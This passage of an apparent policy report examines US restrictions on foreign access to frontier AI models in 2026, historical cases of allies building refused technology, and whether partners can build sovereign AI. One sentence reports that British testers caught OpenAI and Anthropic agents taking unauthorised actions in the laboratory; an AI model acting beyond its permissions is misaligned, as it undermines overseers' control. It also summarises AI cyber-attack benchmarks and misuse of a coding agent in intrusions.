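Congress could settle part of this by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend BIS's authority to the remote use of items that export law already covers. Representative Michael Lawler, who introduced the bill, told Congress that the physical controls do not apply to remote access. According to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), the House passed the bill, but by mid-November it had not become law. WilmerHale reads BIS's support for the bill as a sign that BIS thought it needed the extra authority.

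In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach three other export bills to the annual defence act, but not the Remote Access Security Act. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) lists the three as the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act, which deal with chips and the machines that make them. If the Remote Access Security Act does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Even if it passes, a court could still ask whether a hosted model is an item that export law covers, because the bill extends control only to the use of such items.

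Legion, an Anthropic customer, sued the government in Washington on 23 June, claiming a contractual right to use Fable 5 and arguing that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion said it had instantly lost its development team's main tool and could never recover the competitive ground. It asked the judge to set the order aside and planned to seek a temporary block on it, according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*. Its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, feared a precedent and asked what would stop the government from doing the same to OpenAI, as reported in Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*.

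A week later, Commerce lifted the order that Legion wanted the court to cancel. Judges often dismiss a case once this happens, although they can continue if the government is likely to repeat a short-lived action. In November, WilmerHale still described BIS's authority over remote access as unclear, so no court seems to have resolved the question.

Anthropic did not join the suit and thanked the administration for working with it. It was already in court with the government over a separate decision to blacklist it as a military supplier. A company in that position has reason to negotiate over a suspension that may end in weeks, before a judge could rule. The legal question can therefore remain unresolved for a long time while the government continues to use the power.

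### The White House's list

An executive order of 2 June, ten days before the Anthropic letter, set up a voluntary arrangement for companies and the government to cooperate on releasing advanced models. Companies soon began to treat it as more than optional. On 26 June another developer, evidently OpenAI with GPT-5.6, said that at the government's request it was releasing its new models first to a small group of trusted partners, whose identities it had shared with the government. It called this a short-term step towards a "repeatable process" for future releases.

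In July, two unnamed sources told CNBC that the administration had started to dictate which companies and other organizations could use the latest models. A White House official denied that the administration approves private companies' releases. Both accounts may be accurate, since a government can influence who receives a model without formally approving its release.

By September, the "trusted partner" programme was in great demand among American companies, but The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reported that people outside the administration still did not understand the process. The administration had published no framework for choosing recipients.

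A partner has fewer rights under this arrangement than an applicant for an ordinary licence, who is entitled to reasons and an appeal. A foreign ministry missing from an unpublished list has no decision to appeal. But the informality helps both sides, because the White House can admit a partner in days without writing a rule that it would have to apply to others.

### British and European access

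European governments received the newest models late, unevenly and mostly for testing. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got Mythos 5 in September after months of negotiation, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) put the delay at three months. Gouin-Peyrot's *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

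By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 to approved Glasswing partners, on 1 September, but ENISA did not get it. The three-month delay had therefore put the EU one version behind. A supplier with a policy of releasing the older generation would want this result, but neither Anthropic nor the White House described the delay as such a policy.

Britain had been in a stronger position because its institute usually tested models before release, under voluntary agreements. But the institute did not get Mythos 5.1 in advance. The Financial Times reported that this was the first major model the institute had missed and that comparable American bodies had access. The Next Web relayed that report without confirming it. In a letter published in September, the institute said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model.

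| Model | American organisations | Britain's AI Security Institute | EU's ENISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Selected organisations from 26 June | Tested the safeguards of Fable 5, its public version, before release | Testing from September |
| Mythos 5.1 | Approved partners from 1 September | No access before release | No access when it began testing Mythos 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Available | Tested before public release | Testing in September |

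The table does not show whether American AI companies were becoming more protectionist in general, as British officials feared, or whether the decision about Mythos 5.1 was an isolated one. The Cabinet Office pointed out that the institute had just tested GPT-6 Astra, which suggested that the decision might be isolated.

A Politico report on 24 September supported the first explanation. The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until the American government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. OpenAI may have been able to share Astra because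 American officials had already reviewed it.

A head start of this kind is rational because a model that finds software flaws helps whoever uses it first. An American agency that repairs its systems before others have the model is safer if the model leaks. Allies also benefit when the flaw is in a widely used product, because the maker sends the repair to all its customers, but they gain nothing when the flaw is in a system that only they use.

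The United States also loses some of the best outside testing under this policy. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and said the British institute has more overall capacity than its American counterpart. In August the British institute's testers had caught agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic taking unauthorised actions in the laboratory. Testers who see a model only after release find its faults when customers are already using it.

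Critics disagreed about what Britain should do. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute called it "unserious" to base a national AI strategy on the institute beyond the next two years, because the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, wanted governments to make independent testing compulsory. But a British testing law would probably cover only models offered in Britain, and Mythos 5.1 was not offered there.

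The request lasted a few weeks. On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was again testing the latest generation of models before release, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* called this a reversal of American policy and reported that Narayan had lobbied for the change. He did not list all the models, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, so the announcement does not show whether the institute ever received Mythos 5.1.

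It also concerned access for testing, which is less than many partners want. Letting a laboratory examine a model for a few weeks does not give hospitals or electricity networks a tool to find their own weaknesses. Narayan mentioned two government pilot projects that had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 possible vulnerabilities, but did not name the models.

When reporters asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Nothing published since gives Britain or the EU a firmer promise. On 3 December American officials met six companies that had signed a voluntary White House accord on AI, and set dates for appointing auditors, forming board committees and adopting internal controls. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists no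 milestones on foreign access.

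## What happened when refused partners built their own weapons and satellites

Countries that could not get a technology from the United States, or could not control it, have built their own atomic bombs, navigation satellites, fighter radars and armed drones. Most took five to fifteen years. Others went without the refused technology for decades, or built everything except one part that they still buy from America. The times given here run from the refusal, or from the decision to build if there was no clear refusal, to the first working version. Armed forces usually waited at least another year for enough units to be useful.

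### British nuclear weapons

Britain merged its atomic bomb project with the larger American one in 1943, and a year later Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to keep cooperating after the war. Roosevelt died in April 1945, and his promise did not bind his successor. American officials could not find their copy of the 1944 agreement, which someone had apparently misfiled as a paper about naval guns. In August 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which barred the government from giving nuclear weapons information to any other country. The law was strict partly because Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had spied for the Soviet Union, was arrested while Congress was debating the bill. British scientists still in the United States lost access to papers they had written days before.

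Britain tested its own bomb off Australia on 3 October 1952, six years after the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 cut off its access to American documents and materials. The factories and laboratories cost about £108 million between 1946 and 1953, less than a fifth of what Britain spent on defence in 1948 alone. Several of the designers had worked at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, and they used what they already knew to follow the design of the Nagasaki bomb as closely as they could.

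In 1949 the Americans offered to set aside bombs in the United States for British use if Britain ended its own programme. The British government replied that a first-class power could not depend on others for such a weapon. It proposed a full exchange of information, with American bombs stored in Britain under British control. Several American officials and senators opposed this, and the proposal was abandoned after British police in February 1950 arrested Klaus Fuchs, another physicist who had spied for the Soviet Union.

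A month after the British test, the United States exploded its first hydrogen device, so Britain was behind again. The cabinet decided in July 1954 to build a hydrogen bomb. The first attempt, in May 1957, produced far less energy than its designers intended, but a test that November succeeded. In July 1958 Congress relaxed the law and the two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement, which restored nuclear sharing.

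The Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, on 4 October 1957 seems to have prompted the talks that led to the agreement, while Britain's bomb weakened opposition in Congress and improved the terms. The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote to President Eisenhower six days after the launch to propose pooling the two countries' resources, a month before Britain's successful test. When the two sides compared weapons in August 1958, the Americans described nine designs and the British seven. Macmillan thought surprise at how much Britain knew had persuaded the Americans to share more than they had planned.

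American sharing then made Britain more dependent on the United States than refusal had. Britain adapted an American bomb because this was cheaper than developing another of its own, and later bought American Polaris and Trident missiles to carry British warheads.

### Galileo and BeiDou

The United States gave Europe access to satellite navigation but no control over the system. Anyone could use the civilian GPS signal, which the Pentagon degraded until May 2000, and most European armed forces had agreements with Washington for military use.

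The European Commission made its first proposal on satellite navigation in 1994 and set out the case for Galileo, a civilian-run system, in 1999. European governments approved Galileo in March 2002, almost two years after the United States had stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal. American officials objected, partly because they feared they could not jam Galileo in a war without jamming their own military signal. A 2004 agreement on frequencies settled most of that dispute.

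*Inside Galileo* draws on Hein's more than two decades of work on the system, including as a German representative in European study groups. Hein considers many of the official arguments for Galileo exaggerated, especially the economic forecasts, but finds two of them sound. Europe wanted to end its dependence on GPS, which the American military runs, and to produce advanced technology itself. A better civilian GPS signal did neither. Europe also built a set of satellites and ground stations that corrects GPS errors, but Hein calls this a patch because it fails if GPS does.

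Galileo began its first public services in December 2016, nearly fifteen years after governments approved it. They had expected deployment to cost about €3.2 billion, with private investors paying a large share. That plan collapsed in 2007. The European Court of Auditors' *The management of the Galileo programme's development and validation phase* (2009) found serious delays and cost overruns and called the management inadequate. French auditors later found the programme 13 years late and three times over budget, according to Spatial Source's *Galileo over budget, 13 years behind schedule*. Much of the delay came from politics within Europe. Member states wanted contracts for their own industries, and their demands shaped even the study meant to define the system's design.

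The finished system is about as accurate as GPS. It may also have helped GPS users. An American colleague told Hein that Europe's decision had been "the best investment in GPS" because GPS then improved after a period of stagnation.

China, more a rival than a partner, joined Galileo in 2003 and helped fund it, then reduced its role as its own system, BeiDou, matured. SCMP's *After 30 years, China's BeiDou GPS rival* dates the start of BeiDou to 1994, after the Yinhe incident of 1993. The United States had suspected a Chinese ship of carrying chemical weapons materials to Iran, and by Chinese accounts the ship lost its GPS signal. China launched its first experimental satellite in 2000, offered a regional service in 2012 and completed a global one in 2020.

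A retired Chinese officer gave a different origin, claiming that China decided to build BeiDou after a failure during the Taiwan Strait missile crisis of 1996 (Chan, *'Unforgettable humiliation' led to development of GPS equivalent*). Work had begun two years earlier, so the failure can at most explain why China expanded the project. *The Research, Development, and Acquisition Process for the Beidou Navigation Satellite Programs* (Pollpeter, Besha and Krolikowski, 2014) confirms that China wanted to rely less on GPS, but it also describes early resistance to the system within China.

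### South Korea's KF-21 fighter

When South Korea chose the F-35 over two competitors in a $7 billion contract, it expected American technology for a fighter of its own. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, offered 21 technologies and agreed to ask the US government about four more. The four were an electronically steered (AESA) radar, an infrared sensor for finding aircraft, a targeting pod and a radio jammer. In April 2015 South Korea's procurement agency learned that the US government had refused all four, according to Defense News' *Tech transfer hobbles South Korea's fighter program* (2015). The losing bidders had promised to share more, but South Korea had wanted a stealth aircraft. By the time it learned of the refusal, it had little bargaining power left.

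*F-35 technologies crucial for future air warfare* (Jun, 2015) reported that South Korea's defence minister went to Washington that October to ask for a reversal. In December, Defense Mirror's *US To Support S. Korea's KF-X Stealth Fighter Program* (2015) reported that the State Department had approved the 21 technologies but still denied the four. South Korea also held talks about less advanced American technologies, according to FlightGlobal.

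The refusal affected some of the four technologies less than others. According to a Korean newspaper report reposted on the blog Pacific Sentinel (2015), the state defence laboratory had already developed the infrared sensor and the targeting pod, and had shown trial versions at an exhibition. The radar was harder to develop. In Defense News' *Seoul debates best strategy to acquire AESA radar* (2015), a spokesman for Korea Aerospace Industries, the aircraft's manufacturer, said developing one would take ten years "at the earliest". His company wanted to buy an American or European radar for the first aircraft and add a Korean one later.

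South Korea did better than that. The laboratory and a Korean company started work on the radar in 2016, and South Korea unveiled a prototype on 7 August 2020, according to Kim's *South Korea unveils indigenous AESA radar prototype for KF-X fighter*. The Israeli company Elta helped with testing, so South Korea still had some foreign expertise despite the American refusal. The air force received its first production KF-21 on 22 September 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's homegrown KF-21 fighter makes 1st sortie to mark delivery* (2026).

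Before the refusal, South Korea had planned to finish developing the aircraft in 2025. It finished in June 2026, so the refusal can account for a delay of little more than a year, though it probably also added to the cost. The planned budget of 18.4 trillion won, about $16 billion, covers the whole programme of 120 aircraft, so it does not show what the four technologies cost.

The KF-21 is less capable than the F-35. Janes, the defence publisher, classes it as a "4.5-generation" fighter, one step below a full stealth aircraft, and estimates its radar's range at more than 100 km. The prototypes made about 1,600 test flights without an accident, according to *Korea Południowa wprowadza KF-21 Boramae. Pierwszy seryjny myśliwiec dostarczony* (2026), a report by the Polish defence site Portal Obronny. The air force expects full readiness in the second half of 2027. The first 40 aircraft will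 mainly fight other aircraft, and 80 more with long-range weapons for ground targets should follow by 2032.

### Turkey's armed drones

Turkey bought unarmed surveillance drones from the United States in the 1990s and from Israel in the 2000s. From about 2008 it also asked the United States for armed Predators or Reapers to use against Kurdish militants, but Congress would not agree. In 2011 the United States instead based unarmed Predators in Turkey and shared their video. Turkey received this lesser capability as a service, so American officials controlled what it saw.

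Turkish companies were already developing drones. The Bayraktar TB2 first flew in 2014 and fired a guided weapon in a test in December 2015, about seven years after Turkey's first requests. It carries roughly 150 kg, less than a tenth of a Reaper's load, and flies much more slowly. But it costs around $5 million, a fraction of the Reaper's price, and Turkey has sold it to more than thirty countries, including Poland, a NATO ally that could have been an American customer.

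Turkey's TB2 drone initially depended on foreign parts. Canada restricted exports of the drone's camera in 2019. It did so again in October 2020, after Azerbaijan used the drone against Armenian forces, and cancelled the export permits in April 2021. The engine's Austrian manufacturer also stopped deliveries to countries whose use of the engines was unclear. Turkey was able to test a domestic camera on the drone within weeks of the second restriction because a Turkish company had been working on one for years. Turkish firms also developed a replacement engine.

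Canada lifted its restrictions in January 2024, after Turkey approved Sweden's entry into NATO. The embargo may have helped in that negotiation, but it did not stop Turkey from making or exporting drones.

### South Korea's missile limits

South Korea accepted American limits on its missiles for 42 years, though for much of that time its industry could have built missiles that exceeded them. It tested its first ballistic missile in 1978. The next year it agreed to limit ranges to 180 km and warheads to 500 kg in return for American help with missile technology.

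The United States relaxed its limits on South Korean missiles in five steps. In 2001, when South Korea joined the Missile Technology Control Regime, the permitted range rose to 300 km. In 2012 it rose to 800 km with a 500 kg warhead, and heavier warheads were allowed at shorter ranges. The two governments removed the warhead limit in 2017, allowed solid-fuel space rockets in 2020 and ended the agreement in May 2021. North Korea's missile and nuclear tests strengthened Seoul's case each time.

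After gaining permission in 2012, South Korea tested a missile with a range of about 500 km in 2015 and one with a range of about 800 km in 2017. This suggests the agreement had held it back more than a lack of skill had. South Korea had also developed cruise missiles that flew much farther, because the agreement exempted those with light enough warheads from the range limit.

The refusal lasted because South Korea relied on American troops and on the American promise to defend it. Breaking the agreement to build a missile would have put both at risk. Few partners depend so heavily on their supplier, so the missile limits are weak evidence of what would happen with a less dependent partner.

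### Jet engines in India and Turkey

Since 1989, India has tried to build its own fighter engine, the Kaveri, originally for the Tejas, a light fighter it was developing at the same time. The Kaveri was too heavy and produced too little thrust, and India separated it from the Tejas project in 2008. In 2011, India's state auditor reported that the engine's estimated cost had risen more than sevenfold, to about 28 billion rupees. A version without an afterburner may eventually power a drone.

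No foreign company had been willing to teach India how to make the hottest parts of an engine. The gas in a modern fighter engine is hotter than the melting point of the turbine blades, so the blades need special alloys, coatings and fine cooling channels. Making these blades depends heavily on the factory experience that Gilli and Gilli call tacit knowledge. The United States did sell India finished engines, which power the Tejas.

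The same project shows how much the type of technology matters. After India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, American sanctions ended Lockheed Martin's help with the Tejas flight-control software. Indian engineers completed the software themselves in under three years, and the aircraft flew in January 2001, using American engines that India already had. After 37 years, India still has no fighter engine of its own in service.

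That dependence has caused delays even without a refusal. India ordered 99 American engines for the Tejas in 2021, but production problems at the manufacturer, General Electric, delayed the first until March 2025. In 2023 Washington agreed in principle to let India build a more powerful American engine and to share much of the production technology. India also plans to develop an engine with the French company Safran.

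Turkey still depends on American engines for the KAAN, the stealth fighter whose development it sped up after losing access to the F-35. The prototype flew in February 2024 with two General Electric F110s, the type used in Turkey's F-16s. In September 2025 the Turkish foreign minister complained that Congress was holding up licences for more of the engines. Turkey is developing its own engine but does not expect it to be ready until the 2030s.

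The supplier of an engine also has a say in the partner's exports. In 2018 Turkey agreed to sell Pakistan 30 attack helicopters for about $1.5 billion. The United States would not license the export of their engine, which was made by a joint venture of American and British companies, and Pakistan eventually abandoned the order.

### Japan's next fighter

Congress banned exports of the F-22 stealth fighter in 1997, and Japan tried for several years to get an exception. The United States instead sold it the F-35, which Japan chose in 2011. Japan flew its own small stealth demonstrator in 2016. In 2018 Lockheed Martin proposed an aircraft that combined features of the F-22 and F-35, but Japan did not take up the offer. It wanted the freedom to modify its next fighter, and in December 2022 it agreed to build one with Britain and Italy.

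The three countries aim to have the aircraft in service in 2035, so its quality and final cost remain unknown. If they succeed, the refusal will have pushed a close ally into partnership with other suppliers. If the aircraft is very late, Japan will have to keep relying on the F-35. Japan had other reasons to build, including that its industry would lose its fighter designers without a new project.

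### The cases compared

| Programme | Withheld | Offered instead | Years to own version | Cost | Quality | Did the supplier relent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British atomic bomb | Nuclear weapons information | Use of American bombs if Britain stopped | 6 | About £108 million by 1953 | Better than the American bombs of 1946, but soon outdated | Not before the test |
| British hydrogen bomb | The same | Limited information | 3 from the decision | No separate figure | Good enough to impress American designers | Yes, in 1958 |
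| Galileo | Control, and full civilian accuracy until 2000 | Free civilian GPS, military use for NATO forces | 15 | Three times over budget | About equal to GPS | On accuracy only |
| BeiDou | The same, and the military signal | Free civilian GPS | 18 for a regional service, 26 for a global one | Billions of dollars | About equal to GPS | On accuracy only |
| KF-21 sensors | Four technologies | 21 others | 5 for a radar prototype, 11 for a production aircraft | About $16 billion for the whole aircraft programme | Aircraft below the F-35 | No |
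| Turkish armed drones | Armed Predators and Reapers | Video from unarmed ones | About 7 | About $5 million each | Much less capable, but widely exported | No |
| South Korean missiles | Range above 180 km | Help within the limits | 42 until all limits ended | Unpublished | Now able to reach all of North Korea | Yes, in five steps |
| Indian fighter engine | Production knowledge | Finished engines | None after 37 | About 28 billion rupees, estimated in 2011 | Too heavy and weak | Partly, in 2023 |
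| Turkish fighter engine | Dependable export licences | Engines for prototypes | Expected in the 2030s | Unpublished | Unknown | Unclear |
| Japanese fighter | The F-22 | The F-35 | Expected in 2035 | Not yet known | Unknown | No |

Suppliers relented in several of these cases, but seldom only because the partner had succeeded. The United States improved the GPS signal before Europe had approved Galileo, and it relaxed South Korea's missile limits as North Korea became more dangerous. Britain's hydrogen bomb is the best example of a partner regaining cooperation by building its own weapon, but Sputnik had already given the United States another reason to cooperate. A partner that starts a programme mainly to win access may finish it without getting any, as South Korea did with its radar.

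### Whether the refusals caused the programmes

Most of these programmes began before the refusal that supposedly caused them. Britain approved a reactor to make plutonium for bombs in December 1945, eight months before the US Atomic Energy Act. South Korea announced its fighter in 2001, fourteen years before it was refused the four technologies. Turkey commissioned a large surveillance drone in 2004, as part of a policy to build up its arms industry.

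The refusals had more influence on what the partners built. Without a refusal, South Korea would probably have put a foreign radar in its first KF-21s, as the manufacturer wanted, and Turkey might have bought a few dozen Reapers and armed its own drones later. Britain, by contrast, turned down an American offer of bombs. Its foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, had told colleagues in 1946 that Britain needed a bomb with a "bloody Union Jack" on top, after an American counterpart talked down to him. Clement Attlee, the prime minister, later said Britain had needed its own bomb because NATO did not yet exist and he feared that the United States would withdraw from Europe.

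An offer of lesser equipment can meet a partner's military need, and sometimes its industry's wish for work. It does much less for a government that wants prestige, and it may make a partner more afraid of abandonment, because the partner would depend on the supplier for one more thing. Free GPS was a generous offer, but Europe's dependence on it became the main argument for Galileo.

### The refusals that nobody remembers

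A list of famous national programmes makes refusal look less effective than it is, because such a list omits the partners that gave up after being refused. Those cases are harder to find, since they leave a letter in an archive rather than aircraft, museums and engineers' memoirs.

Suppose a supplier refuses 20 requests. Twelve partners never start a programme, four start one and abandon it, and four succeed after 5, 6, 8 and 9 years. A historian who studies only the successes will report an average denial period of seven years. But after twenty years, 16 of the 20 partners still lack the technology, so the typical denial period is more than twenty years. The same error affects any estimate based on the table above, which includes few failures.

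Argentina developed the Condor II missile in the 1980s with money from Egypt and Iraq and help from European companies. A new government cancelled it in the early 1990s, after suppliers cut off parts under the new Missile Technology Control Regime and Washington pressed Argentina to stop.

However, an abandoned programme is not always a success for the supplier. The United States refused to sell Taiwan new fighters in 1982, so Taiwan developed a fighter of its own with help from American companies and flew it in 1989. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush agreed to sell Taiwan 150 F-16s, and Taiwan cut its order for the domestic fighter from about 250 to 130. Like Australia with its electronic equipment, Taiwan had less need of its own aircraft once it could buy a better one.

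No study seems to have taken a full list of refused requests and tracked what each partner did next. Such a list would be hard to get because governments usually keep licence refusals secret. The closest evidence comes from nuclear weapons, where researchers have counted failed projects as well as successful ones. In *Botching the Bomb* (2012), the political scientist Jacques Hymans found that all seven countries that launched dedicated weapons projects before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Only three of the ten that started later had succeeded, and they took about 17 years.

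Hymans attributes this mainly to bad management rather than to export controls, which became stricter in the 1970s. Many of the later projects belonged to governments that interfered with their scientists. The physicist Scott Kemp also doubted that the controls were effective. He reviewed the development of gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, in twenty countries and concluded in 2014 that even developing countries may be able to build them on their own. Both studies look at countries that tried to build something, so neither shows how many governments a refusal discouraged from trying.

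### What goes with a short denial period

Comparing different technologies within one country gives the best evidence in these cases, because the country's wealth, politics and alliances stay much the same. India replaced American flight-control software in under three years but could not make a fighter engine. South Korea built its own radar, but its KF-21 fighter flies with American-designed engines. Turkey exports drones worldwide but is still waiting for American engines for its stealth fighter. In all three countries, engineers replaced electronics and software much sooner than engines, which depend on special materials and long factory experience.

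A refusal is also likely to delay a partner only briefly if the partner's engineers have already worked on the refused technology. Britain had scientists who had helped build the first atomic bomb, and South Korea's laboratory had trial versions of two of the four refused items within months of learning of the refusal.

The delay is also shorter when the partner can buy the difficult parts elsewhere or will accept a weaker product. Both were true of Turkey. The early TB2 drone used a Canadian camera and an Austrian engine, and it met Turkey's needs while carrying a small fraction of a Reaper's load. By the time the embargoes on those parts began, the drone had been in service for years and Turkish companies had substitutes almost ready. The same embargoes in 2014 would probably have done more damage.

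Money and political priority help, but they don't guarantee quick results. Europe had enough of both to finish Galileo, but took nearly fifteen years because so many governments had to agree on the design and share the work.

A supplier therefore gains more lasting influence over a capable partner by controlling one hard-to-make component than by refusing to sell a whole system. South Korea may sell the KF-21 abroad, but it will need American permission for each sale as long as the aircraft uses an American engine.

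## Whether partners can build frontier AI of their own

Partners that want their own frontier AI models face much the same problem as India and Turkey do with their fighter jets. They can do most of the work at home but have to import one component that is extremely hard to make, in this case the advanced chip. They also have an option that air forces lack, because Chinese companies publish models that are several months behind the best American ones, and anyone with enough hardware can download and run them.

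### What a frontier model requires

To build frontier AI, a government needs chips, electricity, money, researchers and training data. *Sovereign by necessity*, a draft paper of August 2026 by Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey, gathers recent cost estimates. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3–5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power. The cost of the final training run for a leading model has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, and if that trend continues, a single run will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Some of the paper's figures come from consultants' websites, so those are only rough.

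The table compares a leading American cluster with public and allied projects. The power figures for Colossus 2 and the European site are estimates based on the paper's ratio of megawatts to chips.

| Site | Status in 2026 | Power (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, United States | Operating, about 550,000 chips | 700–1,000 |
| UAE campus | Planned with the United States | 5,000 |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia | Target | 2,200 |
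| One EU "gigafactory" | Planned, about 100,000 chips | 130–180 |
| Isambard-AI, Britain | Operating | 5 |

The EU plans four or five gigafactories, which together would hold fewer chips than Colossus 2 has now. The Gulf states plan to build on the American scale, but under the UAE's 2025 agreement most of the chips would go to American companies.

Chips are the input to frontier AI that the United States controls most directly, because American companies design the best ones. But a Taiwanese company makes them on Dutch machines, so the United States does not control the whole supply chain. Partners have their own electricity and money, and often the best data in their own languages. Researchers can go wherever they like. Many have gone to the United States, although the number moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017, according to Stanford University figures that the paper cites.

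A rough calculation shows how far behind a smaller budget would leave a partner. Better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, which is a factor of 2.8 a year. If a partner always spends a fraction f of what the leader spends on its final training run, then:

Lag in years = ln(1/f) / ln(3.5 × 2.8)

A partner that spends a tenth as much as the leader is about one year behind, and one that spends a hundredth is two years behind. To stay a year behind, the first partner must multiply its spending by 3.5 every year, as the leader does. These estimates assume that the partner's researchers know everything the leader's do, so the real lag would probably be longer.

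### The argument from a partner's side

*Sovereign by necessity* considers what the American directive of June 2026 means for countries that depend on foreign AI. It argues that access to frontier models is becoming part of national cyber defence, that a foreign government can revoke this access, and that most countries cannot solve the problem by training their own.

The argument begins with evidence that attackers already use advanced AI. In 2025 Anthropic caught a group, which it linked to the Chinese state, using Anthropic's coding agent to attack about thirty organisations. The agent did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work, though only a few intrusions succeeded. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that the best public model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as the best one eighteen months earlier. A full attempt at the simulated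 attack cost about £65.

The directive then showed that allies could lose their own tools without notice or compensation. Companies that used Anthropic's models through large cloud platforms lost them too, because the order applied to the model's supplier. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that attackers can keep using published models or ordinary commercial accounts. A partner could therefore lose the best defensive tools while still facing attacks made with models almost as good.

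They consider frontier training out of reach for countries that start with little capability, and see no state outside the United States and China on a credible path to it. Such countries can afford smaller projects. Computers within the country that run published or licensed models for government and essential services would cost from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting a published model to a national language costs less than $10 million, and a team to test and operate models costs tens of millions a year.

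Britain has bought most of these. Its public AI computing grew from about 2 to 21 exaflops (billions of billions of operations a second) within a year of a January 2025 plan. British firms are using Isambard-AI to build a national open-weight model, due in late 2026. Britain still lost access in June with everyone else. The paper concludes that Britain's remaining exposure is mainly diplomatic and recommends that partners negotiate published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation and exemptions for allies.

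One objection is that June was an exception. The paper replies that governments tend to reuse powers they have tried. Later events support both views, since the White House held up British testing of new models in September but relented within weeks.

The paper's claim of urgency is less convincing. It cites no attack on an ally that the withdrawn models would have stopped, and much of its evidence on attackers comes from Anthropic's account of its own product. It also accepts that basic security failings still cause most successful intrusions, and that a government with little money would almost certainly get more protection today by fixing them than by training a model. The paper's recommendations are easier to defend than its warnings, because domestic computing capacity and trained staff are useful even if the United States never cuts anyone off again.

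### How far behind the published models are

The paper's main fallback is an open-weight model that the partner stores and runs at home. Nobody can withdraw it once the partner has a copy. Its usefulness as a fallback depends on how far it trails the best closed models.

In May 2026 Epoch AI, an American research institute, estimated that the best open-weight models were four months behind the best models of any kind. It compared them using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. For each day from January to late May, its researchers took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. They then averaged these gaps. Because the scores are uncertain, they used a generous test, counting an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of repeated statistical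 samples. When they required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, tested only the cyber skills of two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Each had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website. Both models also attempted AISI's 32-step simulated network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

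| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| Simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The lag had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. AISI gives less weight to the network result because it has fewer tests of that kind. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3's lag on cyber skills at 6 to 7 months, so the lag may have stopped shrinking.

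These estimates are probably somewhat low. Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests, and Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private ones. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. American companies also keep some of their best models unreleased, so comparisons can't include them.

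### Why a few months can matter a lot, or very little

The lag measures how long ago a closed model performed as well as today's open one, not how much the best closed models have improved since. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compared models on a widely used index in June 2026. The open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model on cyber tasks at its release, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

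Small differences in reliability at each step add up over long tasks. A model with a 98.6% chance of completing each step of a 32-step attack completes the whole attack about 64% of the time, while a model with a 93% chance does so only 10% of the time. Actual results in July were close to these numbers. According to a joint British and American assessment cited in *Sovereign by necessity*, the strongest closed models finished the simulated network attack in six or seven of ten attempts, while Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 finished it once. Kimi K3's success came only three months after Mythos Preview became the first model of any kind to finish the attack.

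Many jobs don't require reliability on such hard tasks. A hospital that wants to sort security alerts or translate letters gains little from ability beyond what those jobs need. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that hardly anyone used DeepSeek's famous R1 model of January 2025 for valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich. A partner could therefore find open models far more useful than in 2025 even if the lag in months stayed the same.

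### What it costs to run one

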